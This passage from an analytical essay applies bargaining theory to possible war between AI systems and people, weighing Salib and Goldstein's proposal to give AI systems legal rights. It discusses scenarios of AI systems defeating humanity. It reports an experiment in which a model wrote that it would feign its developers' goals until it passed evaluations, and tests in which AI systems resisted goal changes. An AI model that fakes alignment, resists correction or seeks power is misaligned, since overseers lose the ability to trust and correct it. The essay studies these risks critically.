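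The model also gives the winner of a war 5,000 and nothing afterwards, whereas in Fearon's model of rising powers the winner keeps the whole prize in every later period. If an AI system that had defeated people could earn 3 a round by working alone, the total earned from trade would never catch up with the total from war. If it could earn 2, catching up would take more than 5,000 rounds.

Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from attacking, they may attack out of fear. At 1,667 trades, a side would have to be 99.9 percent sure of the other's peaceful intentions before trading was worth the risk. If trade were worth 10,000 to each side, it would have to be only 17 percent sure. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both sides might still attack, and argue that legal rights would help by showing AI systems that people intend to cooperate.

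They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. Ruggiero's findings on trade between states were more mixed. None of these studies involved a trading partner that could copy itself or quickly become much more capable.

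Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves freely, or to keep their activities private. AI systems that own property would also have something to lose, so courts could fine them for breaking these rules.

They argue that rights are unlikely to increase the overall danger, partly because AI systems in this position would attack even without rights. This follows only if the original game is right. If AI systems without rights would often stay peaceful, giving them wealth could create a new danger.

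### One humanity and one AI

Both papers mostly treat people as one side and AI systems as the other. Real AI systems will deal with particular companies, governments and customers, whose interests differ. For example, Salib and Goldstein note that a company gets most of the benefit of shutting down a system with unwanted goals, while everyone shares the risk that the system will retaliate. This agency problem could make the company more willing to attack than the public would be.

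They defend the assumption of a single AI by arguing that copies with identical goals that can coordinate would act as one decision-maker. The first very capable system might also discourage investment in others. But copies with identical goals can still be rivals, for example if each tries to maximise the computing power under its own control. Several companies are also trying to build such systems, so the first may not be the only one for long.

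In reply to a similar objection, Goldstein argues that AI systems wouldn't need a government to fight. They could start with strikes or pooled money and later protect and tax one another, or they could fight a guerrilla war without much coordination. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these possibilities is.

More parties could make peace either harder or easier. An AI system might join one company or government against another, and then there may be no division that every possible alliance would accept, as in the three-state example. But if no single attack could defeat everyone, courts and police would survive to punish the attacker. That would weaken Salib and Goldstein's argument that nobody could enforce a promise of peace.

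### What if one side is far stronger?

A more basic objection is that a vastly superior AI system would not need to bargain. Goldstein agrees that his analysis doesn't apply to such a system and compares the situation to people stepping on anthills.

A bargaining range still exists even then. Suppose an AI system has a 99.9 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only 0.1 percent of the resources. The system would still prefer a deal that gave it slightly more than 99.8 percent to war. But people would be bargaining over the last 0.2 percent, and negotiating could easily use up more resources than that.

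Salib and Goldstein think an AI system would have to be extremely powerful to have no reason to cooperate. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can do 1,000 units of research or 100 units of maintenance, while a person can do one unit of research or ten of maintenance. If the person spends an hour on maintenance, the AI system saves six minutes, in which it can do 100 units of research.

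This shows that trade can be useful to the AI system, but not that people are safe. If the energy that supports the person for that hour could run the AI system for another 12 minutes, the system would gain 200 units of research by taking it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that keeping people alive could take more resources than it is worth to AI systems. They expect more powerful systems to find ways around such shortages, for example by developing fusion power, but this is conjecture, as is their expectation that systems of moderate power will dominate in the short and medium term.

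If people expect an AI system to become so much stronger than they are that it no longer needs them, they have reason to attack while they still can, and the system has reason to expect that attack. Trade removes the reason to attack only if both sides believe that trade will stay worthwhile or that limits on the system's growth will hold.

### Bargaining between AI systems

AI systems may also have to bargain with one another, for instance over a legal settlement or the use of computers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, is an early statement of the research agenda. It groups the abilities that cooperation needs under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

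AI systems might differ from states most in their ability to commit. Each side in Salib and Goldstein's game could be required to hand its decision to a computer program that can read the other side's program. Both sides could then submit a program that attacks unless the two programs are identical. Each would get 3,000. A side that switched to a program that always attacks would get only 1,000, because the programs would no longer match and the other side's program would attack too. Peace would therefore be stable even in a single encounter, without any court or future trade.

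The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games of this kind in 2004. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published a less restrictive version in June 2026. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* divides the process into two phases. In the first, each AI system can commit to limits on how it will bargain, find out or avoid finding out what the other has committed to, or prepare in some other way. In the second, each knows the other's program, and they either reach compatible demands or take the actions they had planned in case bargaining failed.

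A commitment can be partial or conditional. A system might promise to accept no less than half unless the other side proves that an earlier promise binds it. It could also leave later decisions to a successor that its developers have trained to follow a particular decision rule.

Such commitments could also cause conflicts. Suppose two AI systems are dividing $100 and fighting is worth $40 to each. If one commits to demanding $55 and the other learns of this in time, the other does better to accept $45 than to fight. If both commit to $55 before learning of each other's commitment, they fight, although each could have had $50. A system may refuse to learn about its rival's commitments so that the rival can't gain by committing first. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because the rival may do the same.

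DiGiovanni's work is conceptual, and it assumes away some of the problems in Goldstein's account. The model has two AI systems with no private information and fully credible commitments, and it leaves out the strategic choices of the companies that build them. DiGiovanni expects to relax these assumptions later.

### What could AI systems prove?

A government can publish a treaty, but it can't show anyone exactly how it will decide next year. The owner of an AI system could in principle let a rival inspect the system's code and weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and run a copy through thousands of simulated crises. If the system couldn't break a promise, the inspection and tests might reveal that.

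Reading a system's weights doesn't yet reliably reveal its goals, and tests can mislead. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude to have unwanted goals. When tested, the model wrote that it should pretend to share its developers' goals until it had passed every evaluation. The experiment shows that a system can behave this way, but not how often one would without such training.

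Inspection has other limits. The owner might hide a second system or replace the inspected one later. The owner might also refuse to show the weights, since a rival could copy them or search them for weaknesses.

These methods would also help less between AI systems and people, because people have no weights to inspect. An AI system might one day prove that it would keep a bargain and still have no proof that people would keep it too.

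### Do the criticisms of the bargaining model still apply?

An AI system is in some ways closer to a unitary actor than a state is. It has no career to protect, and its copies can exchange information much faster than officials can. But it may still pass on distorted information, because a system rewarded in training for reports people liked may have learned to tell them what they want to hear. Copies with different instructions may also work against each other.

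Historians can look for minutes and diaries that show what a government's leaders wanted. An AI system can write down its reasoning, but the writing may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals. These tests support the premise that the goals of AI systems can conflict with their developers' wishes, but they are much weaker evidence that such systems would have stable, long-term aims worth fighting a war for.

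Clausewitz's friction would still matter. AI systems don't get tired, but they can lose connections, misread sensors and make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Two well-informed sides could disagree about how often these failures would happen, especially before anyone had fought such a war.

People would remain divided among companies, governments and armed forces, so an AI system would have to decide whose promises to believe. A company might promise not to delete a system, and its government might then order the deletion. Salib and Goldstein argue for giving AI systems legal rights partly because a law would be harder to reverse than a company's promise. But a later government could repeal the law, and an AI system that expected this would have less reason to hold off from conflict.
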